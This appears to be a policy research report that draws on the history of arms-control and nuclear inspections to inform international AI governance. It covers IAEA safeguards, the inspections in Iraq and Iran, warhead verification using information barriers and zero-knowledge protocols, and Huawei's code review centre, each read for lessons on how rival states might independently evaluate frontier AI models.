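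An ABACC official told IPS that the agency's approach could help India and Pakistan or the two Koreas. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) also considers whether it can be exported. The main reason to doubt this is that much of the trust came before the agency. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), written from inside the agency, describes it as the result of a process of confidence building. ABACC's inspectors also have an easier task than AI testers, because they can weigh and count nuclear material. A and B could more easily copy the division of labour. B's scientists would test A's AI model, but they would use questions, methods and machines that belonged to a joint agency, and would leave the equipment behind when they finished.

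### Satellites as a check on inspectors

Washington and Moscow first relied on their own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, to verify arms control. They added data exchanges and on-site inspections only later, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

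The INF Treaty protected this kind of observation. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. For up to three years, each could also ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to roll the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request. Leklem and Maheshwari found 10 clauses against interference and 7 against concealment in the Uppsala data, all in bilateral agreements.

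Such sensors let a state check the reports of any inspector, including a neutral one. If a satellite shows 30 launchers at a base where the inspectors reported 20, the state that owns the satellite knows something is wrong, whether the inspectors were careless, corrupt or deceived. Inspectors who know this have less reason to hide what they find.

B would have a partial substitute once A's model was on sale, because its scientists could use the model like any other customer and compare their results with the evaluator's verdict. But the safeguards that a proper evaluation switches off would still be on, and the scientists could not test a model that A kept for its own use. Leklem and Maheshwari suggest that states could monitor electricity use, chips and cloud services by their own means. That could reveal an undeclared data centre, but not whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

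### The inspection nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. Inspectors from the convention's own organisation in The Hague carry it out. The accused state has no veto, and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

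No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although states have often accused each other of violations. The United States has accused Iran, for example, and Cuba has accused the United States. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead.

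Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but an accuser may have other reasons to hold back. It must say where to look, which can reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but that is hard to judge while the right goes unused. The 9 challenge provisions that international bodies run are therefore much better evidence of whom negotiators wanted to run inspections than of whether the arrangement succeeds.

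The INF Treaty gave each side a quota of routine inspections, so neither had to accuse the other of a violation or explain why it had chosen a particular base. Apart from the permanent teams at the gates, each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A and B could likewise give each other a yearly quota of tests, with the tester choosing the models. However, INF inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list, and A's testers could choose only among the models that B had declared. Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap.

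### Reciprocity between two AI powers

In most of this history, rivals have relied on reciprocal inspections instead of a neutral third party. Each government believed its own inspectors and knew that if it obstructed the other's team, its own team could expect the same. The obvious equivalent for A and B is to test each other's models at the same time and under the same rules.

This works best if both sides have about the same amount to lose. If A's model is a year ahead, B's testers may learn a good deal about how to build a better one, while A's testers learn little. The Magna plant in Utah shows that negotiators can create some symmetry where none exists, but the United States gave up far less by allowing inspectors at the plant's gate than A would by giving B access to a leading model.

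Inspectors under the missile treaties also needed much less access than AI testers would. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that their work was mostly simple measurement. At Votkinsk, they did it from outside the factory. These precedents support letting a rival's experts in, but none gave the experts something they could copy and take home.

Reciprocity also does little to reassure other countries. A and B might each be satisfied with what their own scientists found, but a dangerous model could harm people in other countries too, and those countries would have to take the word of two rivals with secrets to protect.

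## What made nuclear inspectors acceptable, and how did they lose trust?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programs on behalf of all its members, rather than having rivals inspect each other. By its own count, it had agreements in force with 191 states by June 2025, including rivals such as India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. It is the obvious precedent for a body that would examine both A's and B's frontier models. Governments have been admitting and obstructing its inspectors for more than half a century.

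### How the agency checks a state's accounts

States that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. They also agreed to safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The template for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

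Under the template, the state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, divides its plants into accounting zones and declares what each zone holds. The agency then checks the declarations with its own measurements. Suppose a plant had 500 kg of uranium at its last stocktaking, has since received 100 kg and has shipped 90 kg. The books should show 510 kg. If a new count finds 508 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", and the agency must state that figure with its margin of error.

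The margin of error can be large. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also seal containers so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and use cameras to record the stores between visits. If the seals and recordings are intact, the inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

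On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and read the plant's records. They give a day's notice at plants with the most sensitive material and usually a week elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. INFCIRC/153 also limits inspection time. For a plant that holds or processes E kilograms of plutonium a year, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is higher. A plant with 900 kg may thus receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, and one with four times as much plutonium may receive only twice as many.

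If the state's information seems inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which covers additional places or involves more work than routine inspections. This requires the state's agreement or, in urgent cases, a decision by the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) still lists special inspections among the powers that some states dispute.

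Routine accounting also covers only what the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a full safeguards agreement was in force. The IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared material and activities too, and in 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A state that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, its relevant research and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can go anywhere on those sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as dust swabs, at places the state never declared. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states.

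### Why governments put up with the visits

Several clauses protect the inspected state, including one that lets it turn down individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector. A state could block inspections by refusing everyone, so repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. A and B would surely want the same right, and might use it to keep out each other's citizens. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model work in the United States or China, so refusals by both sides could leave an evaluator short of competent staff.

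The agency must also protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, though it may tell its Board what the Board needs to know. The Additional Protocol adds rules on staff contracts and the handling of suspected leaks. Under similar rules, B would learn the evaluator's conclusion about A's model, but not the prompts that drew out the model's dangerous abilities.

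The agency also has a general duty to interfere as little as possible. It may request only the minimum information it needs, and if a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking them to Vienna. They may not operate equipment themselves and must ask the plant's staff to do it. AI testers could follow part of this rule by letting A's engineers run the computers. But the testers would still have to choose what the model does, because they can't learn its abilities while it is idle.

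The Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see during a visit to protect commercial information, to keep knowledge that would help others build weapons from spreading, or for safety and security. But inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Brazil, which has not adopted the protocol, obtained something similar in 2004 for its new enrichment plant at Resende. It hid the centrifuges that enrich the uranium behind panels, and after months of argument the agency settled for a better view of the pipes and valves around them. Uranium has to enter and leave through those pipes, so inspectors could follow it without seeing how the centrifuges worked. Managed access to an AI model would need a similar point where testers could observe its dangerous abilities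 without getting access to its weights.

These clauses probably explain only part of why states accepted inspectors. Most of the inspected states had given up nuclear weapons and had no military secrets in the inspected buildings. Membership also brought them nuclear technology and training. And an inspector who counts a plant's uranium leaves with nothing valuable, whereas a tester with access to a model's weights could copy them.

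### What the nuclear powers kept out

The NPT recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. None of them is obliged to accept safeguards. All five have signed voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA may inspect whichever of their peaceful nuclear facilities they choose to offer. According to *IAEA safeguards*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, they did so because other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Britain can withdraw a site or material from its agreement for reasons of national security.

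The American exemption is just as broad. The government reserves the sole right to decide what to exclude in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), documents that Secretary of State Colin Powell and President George W. Bush sent to the Senate. The documents state that the United States would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civilian locations, and that "The Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case."

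The IAEA's findings about these five countries are correspondingly narrow. For 2024, it concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" there had remained in peaceful use. It has never counted or verified the nuclear powers' arsenals, which are what they fear in each other. It worked with Washington and Moscow on checking surplus weapons material under the Trilateral Initiative, but the initiative ended in 2002 without being put into use.

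For an AI evaluator, the most important part of the agency's record is its dealings with the nuclear powers, because the United States and China would hold a similar position in any AI agreement. The agency's experience comes overwhelmingly from states without nuclear weapons. Many states will accept an international inspector, but the United States and China have accepted one only where they had little to hide.

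Powell wrote, however, that the American voluntary offer, first announced in 1967, was critical to winning acceptance of the NPT in countries such as Germany and Japan. A and B might likewise open some of their commercial models to an evaluator to persuade other countries to do the same. That would help build up the evaluator, but B would learn nothing about the models A most wanted to keep private.

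### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had a small budget and needed specialists quickly, so it borrowed most of its inspectors from national governments, which kept paying their salaries. Because Iraq was hiding things from it, UNSCOM also relied on American spy planes and intelligence from several countries.

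The arrangement made UNSCOM effective. In 1995 its inspectors traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and Iraq, unable to account for them, admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors' methods were also useful to people with other aims. UNSCOM ran its own operation to intercept Iraqi communications and find out how Iraq was concealing weapons, and the same intercepts could reveal how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards moved him around.

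Iraq had long said that UNSCOM was full of spies. In January 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had used the commission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. In March they reported that American intelligence had also hidden antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's cameras, without telling the commission, and had used them to intercept military communications unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone. If the March reports were right, he may have sincerely believed this, but his sincerity would have done little to reassure Iraq.

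By then the inspections had ended. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included the organisations that protected Saddam, and inspectors had visited some of their buildings. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees rather than experts on loan, and their pay came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue that the UN controlled. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted tips from national intelligence services but insisted that no information should go back to them. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for three years, then let it in under the threat of invasion in late 2002. In less than four months its teams carried out 731 inspections and found no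 evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, although Blix said that many questions remained open. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and their own search found no stockpiles.

An AI evaluator could copy UNMOVIC's rules on staff and money more easily than anything else in this history. Following them would be expensive, because borrowed experts are often the best ones and a permanent international staff would have to compete with AI companies for people. The rules also wouldn't stop anyone from hiding an antenna in the evaluator's equipment. Even if UNSCOM's leaders had been entirely honest, somebody else would still have been using their equipment, so A would need to inspect the evaluator's machines as carefully as its staff. An independent evaluator can also report accurately and still fail to convince an accuser that has already made up its mind, as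 UNMOVIC failed to convince Washington.

### Iran and the cost of a verdict

The agency's relations with Iran broke down differently. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and for years Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. On 12 June 2025, amid talk of an impending Israeli attack, the Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement (UN Geneva, 2025). Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

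Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, and that on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. The Board passed another resolution on 20 November, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war.

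Inspections briefly seemed set to resume in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Grossi said the memorandum explicitly required his agency to supervise Iran's nuclear material. President Trump announced that Iran had accepted inspections for "Infinity", but Iran's foreign ministry denied any new commitment and ruled out visits to the damaged sites, according to Mohammed, in *IAEA Chief Confirms Nuclear Inspections Under New Deal Despite U.S.-Iran Rift*.

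By September the two countries were exchanging strikes again. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and 8 members abstained. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

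In November the agency was still shut out of the bombed sites, and in the latest quarter it had inspected only the Bushehr power station, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At the end of the month the head of Iran's nuclear organisation again rejected demands for inspections, ANI reported in *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

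Just before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent suitable for a weapon, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. A year later, the agency could not say how much remained or where it was. Its staff could see vehicles outside a storage tunnel in commercial satellite images, but could not tell what the vehicles were doing there.

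Najafi has a point about bias on the agency's Board, which gives the verdict, because its members are governments and their votes largely follow their alliances. There is much less evidence that the inspectors who supplied the facts were biased. Iranian officials and media have also alleged that confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists, reached Israel through the agency. The allegation is unproven, but any inspectorate would find it hard to refute, because it would have to show that none of its staff had ever passed anything on.

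Iran also had other reasons to keep inspectors out. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, long before the war, and if it wanted to hide its enriched uranium, accusing the inspectors of bias would be a convenient excuse. The danger from air raids may not fully explain the lack of access. In early June 2026 Iran let inspectors into Bushehr, where it had reported attacks in March and April. But in that quarter the agency had no access to ten other declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had left undamaged.

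Still, each break in cooperation after June 2025 followed an attack or a Board vote, not a dispute over a measurement. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports Najafi's complaint that critics who blame Iran for the disruption are confusing cause and effect. Nobody has shown that the June 2025 vote caused the bombing, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. But other governments could conclude that a finding against them might come just before an attack, and that Iran had not protected its sites by declaring them.

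State A would therefore care as much about what happens after a failed test as about the test itself. If failing means a delayed release and a second examination, A can risk letting the evaluator in. But A has good reason to refuse even a perfectly fair evaluator if B might use the same finding to justify sanctions, sabotage or worse. Iran, for example, still agreed on procedures in Cairo with inspectors it had accused of bias. It abandoned those procedures when the Board, which the inspectors do not control, voted against it again.

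### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Several public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the agency as a model for governing AI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took up the idea during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* says the new body would need access to the largest data centres and the AI systems in them, and credibility as a competent and neutral finder of facts. Brundage favours creating one, but he stresses that the agency largely had both access and credibility, that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, and that war still broke out.

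Wasil (2024) had reached a similar view before the war in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* The agency can inspect and report, but only governments can act on its findings. Wasil points to Syria, where inspectors found violations of the chemical weapons ban but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, and to the United States, which left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018. But he argues that an AI agreement need not be permanent to be useful, since even ten or thirty years of restraint would give scientists time to learn how to control more advanced systems.

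Other objections concern the technology. Safeguards depend on counting a scarce material, and AI has nothing quite like it. Removing 2 kg of uranium from a store leaves the store 2 kg lighter, but copying A's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would still balance after a theft or a secret transfer. A seal on the computer that holds the file wouldn't help if someone had already taken a copy.

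The usual reply is to count the chips. Brundage thinks that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for producing them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses how feasible AI versions of 24 of the agency's tools would be. She takes no side on whether a new agency should exist.

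For example, she rates a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent. The agency already has such a system, which searches the web automatically, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. She rates voluntary reports by AI companies, on subjects such as misuse or outside audits, as moderately feasible. She gives a low rating to a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, because it would first require a central authority with the power to demand it.

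The easiest tools to copy are thus the ones that require the least from A and B. None of the three would show whether A's model exceeds the agreed limit on help with biological weapons. They would be more useful for detecting hidden models, since a company that had bought far more chips than its declared data centres contain would have to explain the difference. Krawec's more general lesson is to compare independent streams of information, as the agency does when it checks a state's declarations against inspections and published sources.

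Counting chips also becomes less useful as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still. He calls this a "last mile" problem and compares it to nuclear inspections in Iran, where inspectors could measure enrichment far more easily than they could learn whether the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb. It would also be hard to learn whether a company has quietly switched off an important safeguard.

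Rules also go out of date. The Additional Protocol has two lists of activities and equipment that states must report, and its drafters made them easy to change. If an expert group recommends an update and the Board agrees, the update applies automatically to every state with a protocol. Mayhew (2023) notes that nobody had used the procedure in 25 years, despite advances in nuclear technology, and Rockwood and colleagues thought an update was unlikely for the time being. A list of dangerous AI abilities would be out of date within a year or two. An easy amendment procedure is evidently not enough when governments can block a change by doing nothing. A and B could instead agree that each set of tests expires on a fixed date, so that doing nothing would leave both without an agreement.

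The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to react. Brundage suspects that some dangerous changes to an AI system could take only hours or minutes, though he admits that nobody knows. Human inspectors on quarterly visits could not keep up with changes that fast. He suggests that AI auditors might, if all sides found them credible, but A and B would then have to agree on whose model should do the auditing.

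## How have inspectors checked objects they were not allowed to see?

Nuclear arms treaties have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count from the outside. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need someone to confirm that a sealed container held one, and no nuclear power would let a foreigner look inside. Inspectors could instead measure the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium gives off, which pass through the container's walls. But a full reading would also reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains, how pure it is and something of its design. For about 30 years, physicists have been trying to build instruments that take the full reading and show the inspector only whether the object passes. Similarly, a country would want any machine that tested its AI model on a rival's behalf to show the rival little more than the result.

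### The last person to touch the instrument

The host, whose warhead is being inspected, needs to know that the instrument won't leak the warhead's secrets, an assurance called host certification. The inspectors need to know that the instrument is genuine and its readings are true, which is called inspector authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that either assurance is fairly easy to get alone, but getting both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. If inspectors bring it straight from their own laboratory, it may contain a hidden transmitter, like the antennas that American intelligence reportedly put in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq. If the host takes it apart to look for a transmitter, the host can also install a chip that makes every object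 pass.

An information barrier keeps the detailed reading inside a shielded system and often shows only a green or red light. This helps the host but makes the inspector's position worse, because an inspector who sees only a green light can't tell whether it reflects a real measurement or was simply wired to turn on.

MacArthur and his colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together, so that both fully understand every part. It should do as little as possible and retain no secret information when switched off. A simple circuit gives the host fewer places to search for a transmitter and the inspector fewer places to search for a rigged chip.

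The host then examines several finished copies in private. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The host is the last to examine the chosen copy in private, but does so before knowing which copy will be chosen.

Suppose an inspector picks at random one of ten copies to use and two others to dismantle, and dismantling always exposes tampering. A host that rigs all ten will be caught. A host has the best chance of success if it rigs three. There is then a 17.5 per cent chance (3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles two unrigged ones. The chance that the inspector dismantles at least one rigged copy is 53 per cent, so a host with much to lose would probably not try.

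Random selection does not expose a flaw in the shared design, because every copy would have it. The inspectors also have to seal or watch the chosen copy inside the host's building until the measurement. Testing it there is awkward because a realistic test needs kilograms of plutonium, which the host owns and would recognise. MacArthur and his colleagues assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

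The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, used a simpler form of host certification. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the plane before the flight to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or provide a plane of its own.

### Three questions about plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes. Some of this material was still in the form of classified parts. IAEA inspectors could not see the classified details because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make bombs.

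In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, describes how the parties settled on a modest goal. The agency would check classified objects without trying to establish that they had ever been part of a weapon. The parties rejected the most ambitious options, which were to confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model, or to follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They looked for a measuring technique that could not pick up secrets, found none, and decided to put sensitive detectors behind an information barrier.

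The barrier would answer yes-or-no questions about agreed properties, or attributes. *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos National Laboratory, records that all three parties worked on the initial design of one such system, which the United States paid for and a Russian weapons laboratory built. According to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, it asked three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
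- Is there more than 2 kg of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material?

The Russian laboratory demonstrated the system to a joint audience in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009, using real plutonium. According to *AVNG system demonstration*, the system had a secure mode that showed only red and green lights, and an open mode that displayed the full data from unclassified plutonium. Inspectors could watch the detectors work in the open mode before relying on the lights.

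By then the initiative had been over for seven years. Its working group had reported in 2002 that no technical problem stood in the way of inspections, though it was judging its own designs, and nobody ever tested them on a host that wanted to cheat. The parties had also nearly agreed on a model legal agreement. But a separate American-Russian deal on plutonium had drawn attention away from the project, and the governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had little interest in it. In Shea's later account, they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The timing suggests that the project ended for political reasons before any technical failure could stop it.

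Yes-or-no answers can still leak secrets if the inspector may keep changing the question. An inspector who knew that a warhead held between 2 and 10 kg of plutonium could find the amount to within 8 grams from ten answers, by halving the range each time. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance. But the host then knows exactly what an object needs to pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Under the three questions above, a plain 2.1 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass as easily as a part from a bomb.

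### Torland and Luvania

In 2007 Norway and Britain began working together to find out how a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could help verify the dismantling of another's warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an information barrier that the two countries designed together and of which each built a prototype. A gamma-ray detector sent data to a battery-powered box of standard electronic parts, which turned on a green or red light and then deleted the data. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module so that they could examine the original. Even after a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

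The two countries tried out the barriers in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed "Torland" and Britain sent inspectors from "Luvania". Over several days, the inspectors followed a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt through dismantling and used the barrier four times to confirm that the radioactive material was there. They marked their seals with glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy. Both teams reported high confidence, although some seals peeled off the painted walls and there were at times so few escorts that inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

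However, the teams had only pretended to certify and authenticate the inspection equipment, and none of their measurements could show that the object was the bomb Torland had declared. The two governments call this the initialization problem. Inspectors can track a container throughout and still not know whether it held a real warhead to begin with.

A second exercise, at a British weapons site in December 2010, went less smoothly. Norway now supplied the inspectors, and the organisers told the British hosts to put security first and wait for requests. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld building plans and details of the container. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable plan for measurements, partly because they could not rule out the host faking them. The two exercises had different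 aims, so they are not a controlled comparison. But the 2009 inspectors had called their hosts' cooperation exemplary, and A and B could hardly count on cooperation like that.

By 2015 the barrier could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and Britain still described it as a research tool. The engineers had written its software in two programming languages to learn which would be easier to authenticate. No treaty required its use, and the two governments thought any such instrument would have to suit the particular treaty and site. They also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those people for confidence in the inspection.

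### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Glaser and his colleagues took another approach, which they first described in 2012 and published more fully in *Nature* in 2014. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their instrument never records a secret, so it doesn't need electronics to hide one.

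The method compares a warhead with a reference warhead, which the inspector might choose from a missile on active duty. A neutron beam passes through each warhead into a panel of detectors, where some of the neutrons create visible bubbles. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of it. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

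In an example with invented numbers, both sides know that the beam would create 1,000 bubbles in one detector if nothing stood in the way. Only the host knows that a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to create 400.

1. In private, the host exposes two panels to neutrons until this detector has about 600 bubbles in each.
2. The inspector chooses at random which panel goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
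3. The beam passes through both warheads and adds about 400 bubbles to each detector.
4. The inspector counts about 1,000 bubbles in both. The other detectors in each panel also show about 1,000, as they would if no warhead had been there.

The counts vary randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Inspectors learn nothing from this variation either, because the host also makes the first 600 bubbles with neutrons, so their count varies in the same way as the count of the other 400.

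Suppose the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 550 bubbles. With an honestly prepared panel the total is 1,150, and the inspector sees the difference. The host could prepare a special panel with only 450, which gives exactly 1,000 behind the fake. But if the inspector puts that panel behind the reference warhead, the counts are 850 there and 1,150 behind the fake. The host has to prepare the panels before the inspector chooses where each one goes, so this trick fails half the time.

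*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round. If each round uses fresh panels and a new random choice, the chance of exposing a fake warhead at least once in n rounds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, or 75 per cent after two rounds and 96.9 per cent after five. The paper gives 95 per cent for five rounds.

Real measurements can also miss a mismatch. If they miss one in ten, the fake has a 55 per cent chance of escaping a round (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the chance of detecting it within five rounds falls to 95.0 per cent. Testing many warheads at once improves the chance of detection. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate that with ten objects, including the reference, and the same error rate, a cheating host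 would escape a single round 19 per cent of the time.

Philippe and colleagues also tried the technique, without using any plutonium, on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a metal hood. When the pattern matched the reference, the counts were uniform apart from the expected random variation. Three of the four altered patterns were easy to detect. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect, and the researchers recommended repeated tests or a stricter criterion for changes that small.

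A panel of American weapons-laboratory scientists examined the proposal in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, praised the inspector's last-minute choice but pointed out that the test proves only that objects match. Without a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, every object could be an identical empty container. A failed test can also reveal secrets, because part of the preloaded picture remains visible if the warhead is slightly out of line or the beam stops early. Even checking that the instrument rejects a fake is therefore risky.

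The panel also noticed a political difficulty. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because that person could have faked the record. But governments usually want to convince other countries too. If B's scientists alone chose the panels, a third country would have to take their word that the choice was random.

### Reading Huawei's code

Software reviewers have sometimes had much more access than warhead inspectors. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied equipment for British telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the company's source code.

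In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, so the government set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members included government officials and representatives of British network operators. Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

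The board's early reports were favourable, but in July 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance" that the centre's work had sufficiently contained the risks to national security. Its 2019 report was harsher and described serious, systematic faults in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it hard to know whether a security fix had reached all of them. British officials did not think the Chinese state had planted the faults.

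The reviewers also struggled to show that the source code they read matched what was running in British networks. Network equipment runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. To prove the match, the centre had to compile the reviewed code itself and get a file identical to the one installed in the equipment. This repeatedly failed because Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled.

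A centre funded by Huawei thus contributed to very damaging findings about Huawei. This is good evidence that the funding did not stop the centre from reporting faults, at least under a board that Huawei did not control. There is less evidence that the centre could have found a flaw that a state had hidden on purpose, because the known faults mostly came from carelessness. The centre's work also did not satisfy the American government, which pressed Britain to exclude Huawei anyway. In July 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, which made its future products harder to assess.

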